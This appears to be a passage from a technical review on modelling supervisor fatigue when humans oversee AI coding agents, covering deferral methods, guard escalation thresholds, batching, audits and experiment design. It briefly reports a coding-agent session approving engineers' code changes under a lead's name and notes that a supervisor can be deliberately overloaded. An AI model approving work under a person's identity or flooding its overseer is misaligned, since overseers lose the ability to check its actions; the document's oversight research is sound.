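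### How EDA-L2D learns from past answers

EDA-L2D applies the time-dependent rule without assuming the shape of the decline. Mou and colleagues built two versions. The first learns a separate deferral setting for each step of a session. The second uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next and also takes as input whether the expert's latest known answer was right or wrong. When the AI handles a case, there is no new expert result, so the network reuses the previous one.

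They tested both versions on three tasks. In the first, the system sorted photographs from CIFAR-10, with three simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of real crowd workers. In the second, it looked for 14 findings in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, with an expert whose accuracy followed an exaggerated version of the weekly pattern in radiology trainees' reports. In the third, it classified tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, with experts who followed three invented curves. The baseline was ordinary learning to defer, which had no information about time.

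| Task and expert | Baseline | One setting per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, gradual changes | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general cohort | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency cohort | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
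| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Each X-ray score is the chance that the system ranks an image with a finding above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These scores come from a separate model for each weekday. A single model for the whole week gained slightly less.

In another test, Mou and colleagues replaced the simulated answers to the photographs with the 200 answers each crowd worker had given. The recurrent network beat the baseline by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated gains, although the smallest could be due to chance. This evidence is useful because real people find some images harder than others. But the workers had labelled every image in their session, so the test does not show how they would have performed if the AI had handled some of the images.

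As mentioned earlier, the recurrent network relied mostly on the timing of the decline, which it had learned in training. For the worker with the sharp decline, feedback on recent answers added only 0.36 points to the network's accuracy. The benefit changed as follows when the feedback was imperfect:

- 0.15 points when results arrived only every ten steps,
- 0.27 points when 30% of the results were wrong,
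- 0.25 points when only a quarter of the results arrived.

For the other two workers, feedback added less than 0.05 points under any of these conditions. When accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for five steps, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers.

The learned timing can also be wrong when sessions run longer than those used in training. Mou and colleagues tested this by adding ten steps. For the worker with gradual changes, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the baseline if accuracy also fell by ten points in the extra steps. The version with one setting per step reused its last setting and stayed ahead of the baseline in every such test. A supervisor who works an unplanned extra hour might therefore be safer with the simpler version.

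### An assumed curve or a record of answers

FALCON and EDA-L2D make different assumptions about what causes an expert's accuracy to decline. In FALCON's simulation, only handoffs tire the expert. In EDA-L2D's simulation, the expert's accuracy changes with every case in the sequence, including those the AI handles, so a handoff doesn't affect accuracy on later cases. EDA-L2D therefore doesn't need to plan ahead and is right to compare only the expert's and the AI's current chances of being correct. For a supervisor who rests whenever an agent decides alone, this rule would hand over too many easy cases.

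FALCON has a different weakness. It tracks the number of cases but not whether the expert's answers are right. A supervisor who arrives after a sleepless night has a workload of zero, so FALCON treats that person as fresh. EDA-L2D can respond to the resulting mistakes, but feedback had only a small effect in its tests, which suggests that it would correct for them only partly.

Other reactive methods also assume that asking experts doesn't affect them. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting systems that can pay for an expert's forecast. Its system learns from past records how the experts' errors vary together, so one expert's forecast also updates its estimates for the others. It then picks the option with the lowest expected cost at each step. With good enough records, it needs no handoffs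 just to gather information. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the system gets feedback only on the option it chooses, so it sometimes chooses at random to learn more.

A modeller could combine the two approaches by correcting a fatigue curve with the supervisor's record. Suppose the curve predicts 95% accuracy, but the supervisor got only 15 of the last 20 cases right. The earlier formula for a new supervisor, with the curve's prediction in place of the group average and m set to 20, gives an estimate of 85%. The modeller could use this estimate for the next decision and the slope of the curve to estimate how much further handoffs would lower accuracy. The combined method needs its own tests, because a wrong slope would distort the plan even if the current estimate were accurate.

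### One load for all agents

FALCON and EDA-L2D handle a single stream of cases. If a developer's five coding agents each ran a separate copy of FALCON, each copy would count only its own handoffs. After 40 reviews split equally among the agents, each copy would have counted 8. The first of Zhang and colleagues' curves gives an accuracy of 98% after 8 cases, but only 83% after the 40 that the developer has actually handled. An agent that would succeed 90% of the time alone would therefore ask for help, even though the developer is less likely to be right.

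The agents therefore need one shared load variable that rises whenever the supervisor answers any of them. It also has to fall during rest, because agents send requests at irregular times and the supervisor may have long gaps between them. A simple update after each answer is

new load = old load × exp(−r/τ) + d,

where r is the number of minutes of rest since the last answer, τ determines how quickly the supervisor recovers, and d is how tiring the new case was. FALCON uses d = 1 for every case and no recovery. Zhang and colleagues plan to let the effect vary with the case, which matters more for a developer, whose requests range from a permission click to a long review.

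Each agent also has to account for all the other agents' later requests. In Wang and colleagues' purchasing study, when the human was rarely available and searching was expensive, agents that ignored one another asked all four of their questions, while agents that paid for shared attention asked three and searched more. If the supervisor tires, the fourth question would also make later answers less accurate.

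### Several requests at once

Cases in a single stream arrive one at a time, but several agents may send requests at once, so the system has to choose how many to pass on as well as which ones. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) solves this problem for a batch of yes-or-no decisions. In its model, the human's rates of correct detections and false alarms depend on w, the number of cases referred from the batch.

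For each case and each value of w, they calculate a referral index:

index = expected cost if the machine decides − expected cost if the human decides at load w.

The human's cost includes a fee for the referral. For a fixed number of referrals w, the best choice is to refer the w cases with the highest indices. The system repeats this for every possible w and keeps the result with the lowest cost. Kaza and colleagues prove that this method is optimal, and in an experiment with people it beat a policy that chose referrals without looking at the individual cases.

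Suppose four agents ask at once, and their chances of being right alone are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. The supervisor becomes less accurate as the batch grows:

| Requests passed on | Supervisor's accuracy | Expected correct decisions out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 2.60 |

The supervisor should get only two of the four requests. The third agent would gain 0.10 from help, but its request would lower the supervisor's accuracy on each of the first two by 0.10. Sending all four would be worse than sending none.

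This method treats each batch separately, so a heavy batch does not affect the next one. For fatigue to carry over, the accuracy figures would have to depend on the shared load as well as on batch size.

Requests may also wait in a queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, consider a platform where software decides which posts go to human reviewers. Their rule sends a post for review only if the harm a review could prevent is greater than the estimated delay it would cause. The estimate rises with the number of similar posts already waiting, so the rule becomes stricter when posts pile up. It works even when the number of available reviewers changes. However, they assume that reviewers always judge correctly, so the rule accounts for congestion but not fatigue.

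The queue also delays feedback, because the system learns whether the AI misjudged a post only after a reviewer has dealt with it. Lykouris and Weng let the software send some posts for review mainly to improve its later decisions, but allow only one such post in the queue at a time. A similar limit would suit a single supervisor, because it would keep handoffs made only to measure accuracy from taking much of their time.

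A system of agents can wait for the supervisor to recover, whereas FALCON must assign each case to the human or the AI immediately. If the supervisor's accuracy has fallen to 65% and the agent has a 75% chance of handling the database migration correctly, the agent is the better choice at that moment. But after a break the supervisor might be right 90% of the time. With the migration worth 30, waiting would gain 30 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 4.5, so the agent should wait if the loss from the delay is smaller than that. Waiting is especially useful for irreversible actions. If agents couldn't wait, they would make a larger number of risky decisions alone whenever the supervisor was tired. Mou and colleagues note that such a shift reduces human oversight, and recommend that experts always be able to override the system.

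### The cost of switching

A supervisor who moves between agents also has to recover the context of each one, which the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues found difficult. Handoff models with one human and one machine already include a switching cost. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future cost under human control, C_H, with the cost under machine control, C_M. An attempt to take over succeeds with probability p and requires a mental effort k. If the human makes this effort whether or not the attempt succeeds, taking over is worthwhile when

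p × (C_M − C_H) > k.

In a driving simulation in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020), a system penalized for switching drivers and for using human control learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and to call the human when traffic increased. Without either penalty, it called the human more often in heavy traffic.

With several agents, the time a switch takes depends on which agent the supervisor has just helped. Suppose four requests are waiting, two from each of two projects, and changing projects takes the developer 1.5 minutes. Alternating between the projects requires three changes, while grouping the requests by project requires only one and saves 3 minutes, enough for one more answer in the running example. If changing projects is also tiring, grouping keeps the load lower too.

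An agent that bids based only on its own situation cannot include this cost, so a central controller has to subtract it from the bid, along with the costs of fatigue and delay.

Suppose the developer has just helped the agent writing tests, and that agent has a follow-up question with a gain of 1.6. Another agent has a question with a gain of 2.0, but switching to that agent reduces the gain by 0.6, to 1.4. If the questions are otherwise equal, the developer should answer the follow-up question first.

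To plan ahead, the controller must track every agent's request, the shared load and the agent the supervisor helped last. Suppose each agent is either working or waiting with an easy, medium or hard question, and the load is a whole number from 0 to 100. Five agents give about 500,000 possible states, which a computer can work through exactly. Ten agents give about a billion, before counting the time of day or how long each question has waited. For larger teams, the controller would need an approximation, such as a policy trained in simulation like FALCON's, or separate bids with shared penalties for fatigue, delay and switching.

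## Setting the escalation rate to avoid overload

Many systems use a single threshold to decide which actions to escalate. A program called a *guard* gives each action an agent proposes a risk score. If the score is below the threshold, the guard lets the action run; otherwise, it sends the action to the supervisor. The *escalation rate* is the share of actions sent to the supervisor.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the supervisor approves it by mistake. A lower escalation threshold reduces the guard's misses but gives the supervisor more to review. If the supervisor tires, the supervisor's extra mistakes can eventually outnumber the dangerous actions that the lower threshold catches.

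### A reviewer with a capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, including the current one, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review C. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, forty reviews past capacity, and then stays there.

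Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 unacceptable, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a small language model, Claude Haiku, scored the rest. Varying the threshold gave these results:

| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
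|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewer's capacity is a poor guide to how many actions to escalate, because the best rate is well above it. Even for a reviewer with a capacity of 10, the best rate is 64%, which means 80 reviews. An exhausted reviewer still catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, whereas actions that the guard lets run get no further check.

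The percentages are high because Turan chose hard cases, two thirds of them dangerous. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so the best escalation rate is probably lower there. Turan claims only that the best rate is below 100%.

### Three policies compared

Suppose the capacity is 25 and the agents propose 100 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The dangerous actions that reach the supervisor are spread evenly among the reviews. If d is the number of dangerous actions escalated and R is the supervisor's average reliability over all the reviews, then

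expected catches = d × R.

If the guard escalates 15 actions, 12 of them dangerous, the supervisor has the capacity to review them all, so R is 1 and the supervisor catches all 12. The guard lets the other 8 of the 20 dangerous actions run, so 40% get through.

If the system escalates 40 actions, 18 of them dangerous, the first 25 reviews are fully reliable. Reliability is 0.02 lower on the 26th review, 0.04 lower on the 27th, and so on up to 0.30 lower on the 40th, for a total loss of 2.4. Average reliability R is therefore (40 − 2.4)/40 = 0.94, and the supervisor catches 18 × 0.94 = 16.9 dangerous actions. About 3.1 of the 20 dangerous actions get through (15%), including the 2 that were never escalated.

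If all 100 actions are escalated, the loss per review grows from 0.02 at review 26 to 0.80 at review 65, which adds up to 16.4. The loss stays at 0.80 for each of the last 35 reviews, adding another 28. The total loss is 44.4, so R is (100 − 44.4)/100 = 0.556. The supervisor catches 20 × 0.556 = 11.1 of the 20 dangerous actions and misses about 8.9, or 44%.

Escalating all 100 actions is slightly worse than escalating only 15. Compared with escalating 40, it sends the supervisor two more dangerous actions and 58 more safe ones, and the extra work lowers the chance of catching each dangerous action from 94% to 56%.

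More escalation helps as long as it increases d × R. Escalating 40 actions instead of 15 raises d by 50% and lowers R by only 6%, so d × R rises. Escalating 100 instead of 40 raises d by 11% but lowers R by 41%, so d × R falls.

### What the result rests on

The result follows from the decline that Turan assumed, as the paper acknowledges. Turan modelled the reviewer as a formula with no recovery and did not fit it to data from people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulates approval requests with a different fatigue model, found that the ranking of policies changed with the fatigue settings.

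The labels are also uncertain because one person assigned them. Turan had a language model relabel the actions in the roles of three reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who approved quickly. Anthropic published the results to support replacing permission requests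 with an automatic check.

The drop fits Turan's model, but the starting level does not. Suppose a supervisor catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. The three policies then let through 90%, 85% and 89% of these actions. Escalating 40 actions is still best, but the choice makes little difference because even a fresh reviewer misses most dangerous actions. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, so a better guard would help such a supervisor far more than a better escalation rate.

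It is also unclear which kind of load causes the harm. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than a million computer reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. The number of visits per year made no difference. If the extra reminders caused the drop, the number accepted per visit would peak at about three reminders, because a fourth would reduce acceptance of the others by more than it added. The study compared clinicians' averages, so it could not detect tiredness within a day. But it suggests that a modeller should track how many requests arrive together as well as how many the supervisor has already handled.

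### Hurry and rarity

More escalation can also make reviews worse even when the supervisor isn't tired. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model reviewers who check AI output while other work waits. In their model, a longer review is less likely to miss an error, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. They show that when the queue is long, a rational reviewer checks fewer outputs and spends less time on each.

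Suppose a supervisor never tires but has only an hour for all the reviews, and misses a dangerous action with probability e^(−t) after reviewing it for t minutes. Fifteen actions get 4 minutes each, 40 get a minute and a half, and 100 get 36 seconds. The three policies let through 41%, 30% and 55% of dangerous actions. The middle policy is again the best, but this supervisor needs more time rather than rest.

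Escalating more safe actions also makes dangerous ones rarer among the reviews, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In the example, dangerous actions make up 80% of the reviews under the strictest policy, 45% under the middle one and 20% when the guard escalates everything. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when 10% of the cells were cancerous, and a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. A guard that escalates many safe actions could likewise cause a supervisor to miss more of the dangerous ones, starting from the first review.

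People who receive too many requests may also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent run every action without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Turan's reviewer always catches at least 20% of the dangerous actions reviewed, but a supervisor who has turned off the requests catches none.

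### When escalating everything is best

The disadvantage of escalating everything depends on several features of the example. This table changes one at a time and gives the share of dangerous actions that get through:

| Change to the example | Escalate 15 | Escalate 40 | Escalate all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 15% | 44% |
| Capacity of 80 instead of 25 | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Full recovery after every 25 reviews | 40% | 10% | 0% |
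| Three reviewers share the work | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Guard chooses actions at random | 85% | 62% | 44% |
| Reliability falls by 0.04 per review | 40% | 21% | 52% |
| All dangerous actions in the second half | 40% | 18% | 76% |

If reviewers have a high capacity or enough rest, or if there are several of them, they can handle all 100 actions with little or no loss of accuracy. The main problem is then the guard's misses, which escalating everything removes. In this example, a single reviewer needs a capacity of about 70 before escalating everything beats escalating 40 actions.

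If the guard chooses actions at random, full escalation is also the best policy, because each extra review is as likely to involve a dangerous action as any earlier one, and the supervisor always has some chance of catching it. Lowering the escalation rate works only if the guard can tell which actions to leave out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a finding that targeted escalation detected about 15% more than reviewing everything, at the same false alarm rate.

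Escalating every action works worse when the supervisor's attention declines faster. It also works worse when dangerous actions arrive late, because the supervisor is already tired from reviewing safe ones. Someone can also overload a supervisor on purpose, so a designer should not rely on the average workload alone.

### A threshold that moves with load

The guard could raise its threshold when the supervisor is busy, judging this from the backlog, a count of recent reviews or an estimate from the surroundings like that of Conklin and colleagues. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) derives such a rule for a team of reviewers with a shared queue. Like Lykouris and Weng's rule for content moderation, it weighs the harm a review could prevent against the delay the review would cause. Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold never falls as the backlog grows. If the guard becomes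 less reliable, the threshold should normally fall, which sends the reviewers more work.

In the simulation, a fixed threshold had an average cost of 58.4, compared with 27.0 for one that changed with the backlog. The difference is probably exaggerated. With the fixed threshold, the five reviewers had an average of only 0.22 tasks between them, counting those in progress, so a lower fixed threshold could have used much more of their time.

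Wang and Rachev assume reviewers are always right. Turan's reviewer tires and never recovers during a session, so raising the threshold after the reviewer has tired can be too late. Suppose the agents propose 300 actions, 60 of them dangerous. Escalating 15 in every 100 throughout lets 46% of the dangerous actions through, and escalating 40 in every 100 lets 55% through. Escalating 40 of the first 100 and then 15 of each later 100 lets 56% through, because the early reviews leave less attention for the later ones. A threshold that follows load is more useful when load can fall again, as a backlog does once the reviewer catches up.

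A higher threshold also lets riskier actions run when nobody has time to check them. For actions that are hard to undo, the guard can refuse them instead. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires the system to deny an escalated action if no reviewer can get to it while it is still reversible. This rule is safer, but the agent needs another way to continue.

### Batching

The supervisor can review a batch of requests in order of risk, which isn't possible when each one needs an immediate answer. In the example with a capacity of 25, suppose the supervisor reviews all 100 actions, starting with the 15 riskiest and then the next 25. Then 10% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 44% when they are spread evenly. Adding low-risk actions at the end does no harm in Turan's model, because the supervisor has already reviewed the riskier ones.

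This result depends on the guard's ranking and on the agents being able to wait. In the running example, a batch could contain at most five requests. Batching suits work that agents can finish before anyone checks it, such as code changes awaiting release.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another form of batching, in which tools ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. These figures do not show that users catch more danger by reviewing plans, because they may just have more opinions about plans than about commands. A safe plan can also lead to a dangerous command, which the guard still has to stop.

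Merging repeated requests is a simpler option. Ancker and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for reminders was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats for the same patient.

### Random audits of unreviewed actions

When the guard escalates 40 of the 100 actions, it lets 60 run, including two dangerous ones. The supervisor could check a random sample of the 60 afterwards, but a sample of six has only a 19% chance of including a dangerous one, so such audits prevent little harm directly. They are mainly useful for estimating how much the guard misses, which the supervisor otherwise learns only when something goes wrong.

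Finding a failure takes many audits if dangerous actions are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether people understand research done by AI, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of the cases fail. At the rate of 2 in 60, reaching the same chance takes about 136 audits, or more than three weeks at six a day.

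Audits can also concentrate on doubtful cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a confidence score to choose which AI decisions to audit, to limit the share of errors that get through. But it assumes that auditors catch every error in the decisions they review, which a tired auditor cannot guarantee. The supervisor can leave random audits until the next morning because the actions have already run, but a check that has to prevent harm cannot wait that long.

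### A second reviewer

Two reviewers can split the requests or both check every one. If they split all 100 actions in the example, each does 50 reviews and 13% of the dangerous actions get through. If both check all 100 and either can block an action, 31% get through, even if their mistakes are independent. Splitting is better here because it halves each person's load and because fresh reviewers in this model never make mistakes.

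Checking twice is more useful when fresh reviewers make mistakes. If each of two reviewers independently misses half the dangerous actions, only a quarter get past both. But the benefit depends on how their decisions are combined. In a study by Epping and colleagues, a majority vote of seven people missed more cancerous cells than one person did when such cells were rare. Majority voting increases misses when each person is more likely to miss a target than to find it. Letting any reviewer block an action avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

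The guard can save the second reviewer for the riskiest cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that covers the trial, this arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced reading work by 44.2%. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from assigning readers by risk.

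### Slowing the agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend setting a maximum review load for each reviewer at each level of risk. If requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. A limit could also apply to each agent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a similar limit for institutions that review submissions, where each submitter would have an allowance and anything above it would go through a more costly route.

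Slowing the agents lets the guard keep a strict threshold, but less work gets done. In the running example, reducing the team from five agents to three lowers requests from about 16 an hour to 11. A developer with a capacity of 25 requests would then reach that limit after two and a quarter hours instead of just over an hour and a half. The average number of agents at work falls from 3.2 to 2.2, so the team loses about a third of its output.

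The slower pace improves accuracy only if the developer recovers in the gaps or does fewer reviews in total. In Turan's model, the hundredth review is equally unreliable whether it comes after six hours or nine. Holding requests back, as in Savla and Frazzoli's queue, also relies on the developer recovering in the gaps.

Wang and Rachev prove that if tasks too risky to automate arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, no threshold can both keep the system within its safety limit and stop the queue from growing indefinitely. For example, a developer who takes 3 minutes per request can answer at most 20 an hour. If the agents propose 24 actions an hour that need review, the only solutions are more reviewers or fewer actions. Agents that wait for an answer before continuing slow down automatically, but agents that carry on with other tasks keep adding to the queue.

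## Testing the model on real supervisors

The best escalation rate, the best bid and the best time for a pause all depend on how quickly the supervisor's accuracy falls. Most of the accuracy curves in these calculations come from simulations or from other kinds of work, such as reading mammograms. A team should check a curve on people who supervise agents before using it.

A model of attention is good enough if it leads to better decisions than a constant would, for people and days outside the data used to fit it. Suppose a supervisor gets 90% of database migrations right in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, with equally many in each, while the agent alone gets 75% right all day. A constant model predicts 80% for the supervisor all day, so every migration goes to the supervisor and 80% turn out right. With a model that predicts the afternoon drop, the afternoon migrations are left to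 the agent and 82.5% of the day's migrations turn out right.

### Varying agents and requests separately

In ordinary work, more agents also means more requests, so a log cannot show which of the two causes mistakes. An experiment can separate them by changing how long agents work between requests. With 3-minute answers, the queueing model used earlier for team sizes gives these average working times:

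| | About 11 requests an hour | About 16 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Five agents | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |

If mistakes increase from the left column to the right, the request rate is the likely cause. If they increase from the top row to the bottom, the number of contexts the supervisor has to keep in mind is the more likely cause. The researchers should also record the actual request rate, which falls if a slower supervisor leaves agents stopped for longer.

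To count missed errors, the researchers have to know where the errors are, so they plant some in the agents' work. The agents should work on a copy of the project, where a missed error does no harm. The planted errors need to be fairly rare, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

The study needs to be large because errors are rare. Suppose 20 people each work one four-hour session in each cell of the table, and one request in ten contains a planted error. They would see about 180 errors at the lower request rate and 260 at the higher one, roughly enough to distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one but too few to compare all four cells reliably. Each person would see about 22 errors, far too few to fit a curve for each person.

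### What to log

The log should record when an agent stops, when the supervisor opens its request and when the supervisor answers. From these times and the planted errors, the researchers can calculate:

- waiting time, from the stop to the opening of the request, split into time when the supervisor was busy with another agent and time when the request simply went unnoticed,
- decision time, from the opening to the answer,
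- missed errors, where the supervisor approves a planted error,
- false alarms, where the supervisor rejects correct work.

An approval in a log does not prove that a person looked at anything. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a startup whose technical lead ran many coding-agent sessions through the lead's account. One session reviewed other engineers' code changes and approved them under the lead's name. A modeller who fitted a fatigue curve to that account's activity would attribute the agent's reviews to the lead, so the lead would appear not to tire.

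Sessions must be long enough for fatigue to appear. At 16 requests an hour, a 20-minute session contains about five requests, which cover only the warm-up on the first of Zhang and colleagues' curves. A four-hour session contains about 64, well past the steepest part of the decline. To measure recovery, half the participants could take a 30-minute break after 90 minutes and the other half after 150. The two groups could then be compared at the same time of day, in the half hour before the later break, when only one group has rested. Varying the starting times would help to separate the effect of the time of day from that of the work already done.

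Simulating a day of supervision is cheaper than observing a real one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The study compared approving each action, automated review by a model, and policies that users wrote themselves. Simulation lets researchers give every participant the same requests, but if the simulated day takes an hour, participants build up only an hour's fatigue.

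### Predicting new people and new days

The modeller can fit the curve to 15 of the 20 participants, predict the results of the other five, and repeat this until each participant's results have been predicted once. This shows how well the model would work for a new supervisor. For supervisors with existing records, the modeller should fit the curve to earlier days and predict a later one. Splitting individual answers at random is too easy a test, because answers from the same bad afternoon would be in both the fitting data and the test data.

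The constant-attention baseline needs the same information as the model it is compared with. If the model uses each person's past record, the baseline should use each person's average accuracy. Otherwise the model could outperform the baseline just because some people are more accurate than others, even if nobody's accuracy varies during the day.

The Brier score is a common way to score predictions. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a right answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. For the supervisor who drops from 90% to 70%, the constant model scores 0.16 and a perfect model of the change scores 0.15. The gap is small because the result of any single request is largely a matter of chance. A modeller should therefore also calculate how many decisions would change and how much those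 changes would gain.

Even good predictions from old records may not hold once the system acts on them, because a new rule changes the supervisor's load. The final test is to randomly assign days to the new rule or the constant-attention rule, then compare missed errors, waiting times and completed work.

### A trial with parallel coding agents

Long and colleagues tested their tool, ParallelPilot, with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. The tool plans which tasks can run together, keeps a log of each session, and shows which agents have finished or need help. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on a small app with the tool and up to 20 minutes on another without it, in varying order. Each app came with six tasks.

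| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

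The tool raised throughput by 63%, but the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, a modest improvement in control could have gone undetected. Still, the contrast with the large gain in noticing suggests that availability and accuracy can change separately. A dashboard can show a developer that an agent is stuck without making it any easier to judge the agent's code. Nine participants found the output equally easy to verify with either setup, four found it easier with the tool and three with the baseline. One said the plan created a tendency to keep going forward and inspect less deeply.

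The trial could not show whether participants missed more errors, because they did not have to review code and nobody measured how accurately they verified it. Long and colleagues did check that each task reported as complete matched a real change to the code. They also warn that 20-minute sessions may underestimate how hard it is to recover context.

Two other features of the trial probably made the tool's advantage look smaller. Fourteen of the 16 participants finished all six tasks with the tool, so they could not complete more. Eight participants used the tool before the baseline session, and six of them reported applying what they had learned to that session, for instance by asking which tasks would change the same file. A trial of an attention model would face this second problem if supervisors learned a better routine under one rule and kept it under the other.

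The main lesson for modellers is that an estimate of how often a supervisor notices requests applies only to the interface that produced it. The extra agent at peak is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it reflects how many agents people chose to run, not a measured limit on how many they could supervise well.

### What supervision consists of

Most of the models treat supervision as answering requests. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, find a wider range of activities. They watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. From these, they identified seven stages:

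- *plan*: set the goal, the limits and the approach,
- *monitor*: watch the agent while it works,
- *wait*: leave it running and do something else,
- *review*: check the finished work,
- *teach*: send the agent corrections,
- *manual fix*: correct the work by hand,
- *update assets*: add what they have learned to instruction files that the agent will use in later tasks.

The researchers had first shown the developers an older five-stage model of supervision, which may have influenced the diagrams. They then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads. The first 30 threads they coded contained 366 passages about review, 230 about updating assets and 204 about planning, but only 73 about monitoring. These counts measure what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

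Planning matters to an attention model because it changes the number of requests. Developers in the threads said that a thorough plan let agents run longer with fewer corrections. In the running example, an agent that works for three hours sends about 12 requests, which take 36 minutes to answer. If 20 minutes of planning doubles the time the agent can work alone, from 12 minutes to 24, it sends six or seven requests, which take about 20 minutes to answer. The load measured from a log of requests would fall by nearly half, but total supervision, including planning, would rise from 36 minutes to 40.

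During the waiting stage, one of the 19 developers planned the next task and another sometimes watched YouTube, so a model should not count all waiting time as rest.

### Self-reported fatigue

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies on mental fatigue from using and overseeing AI tools. According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Respondents reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and much lower productivity with four or more.

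These are correlations between people's own reports. Someone in a demanding job may have more AI output to check and also be more tired for other reasons. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said yes when asked if they had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. The question includes AI as the cause, so each yes includes the respondent's own explanation of the fatigue. The answers also do not show how often the fatigue occurs. BCG, the consultancy behind the survey, writes only that AI tools may be causing the exhaustion.

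The survey therefore supports including fatigue in a model but does not provide a value for it. The drop at four tools does not imply a limit of three agents, because a developer can run five sessions of a single tool. Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology firm, where researchers found that AI tools increased workloads and led to more burnout. Burnout over months differs from a fall in accuracy during an afternoon and may need a separate model.

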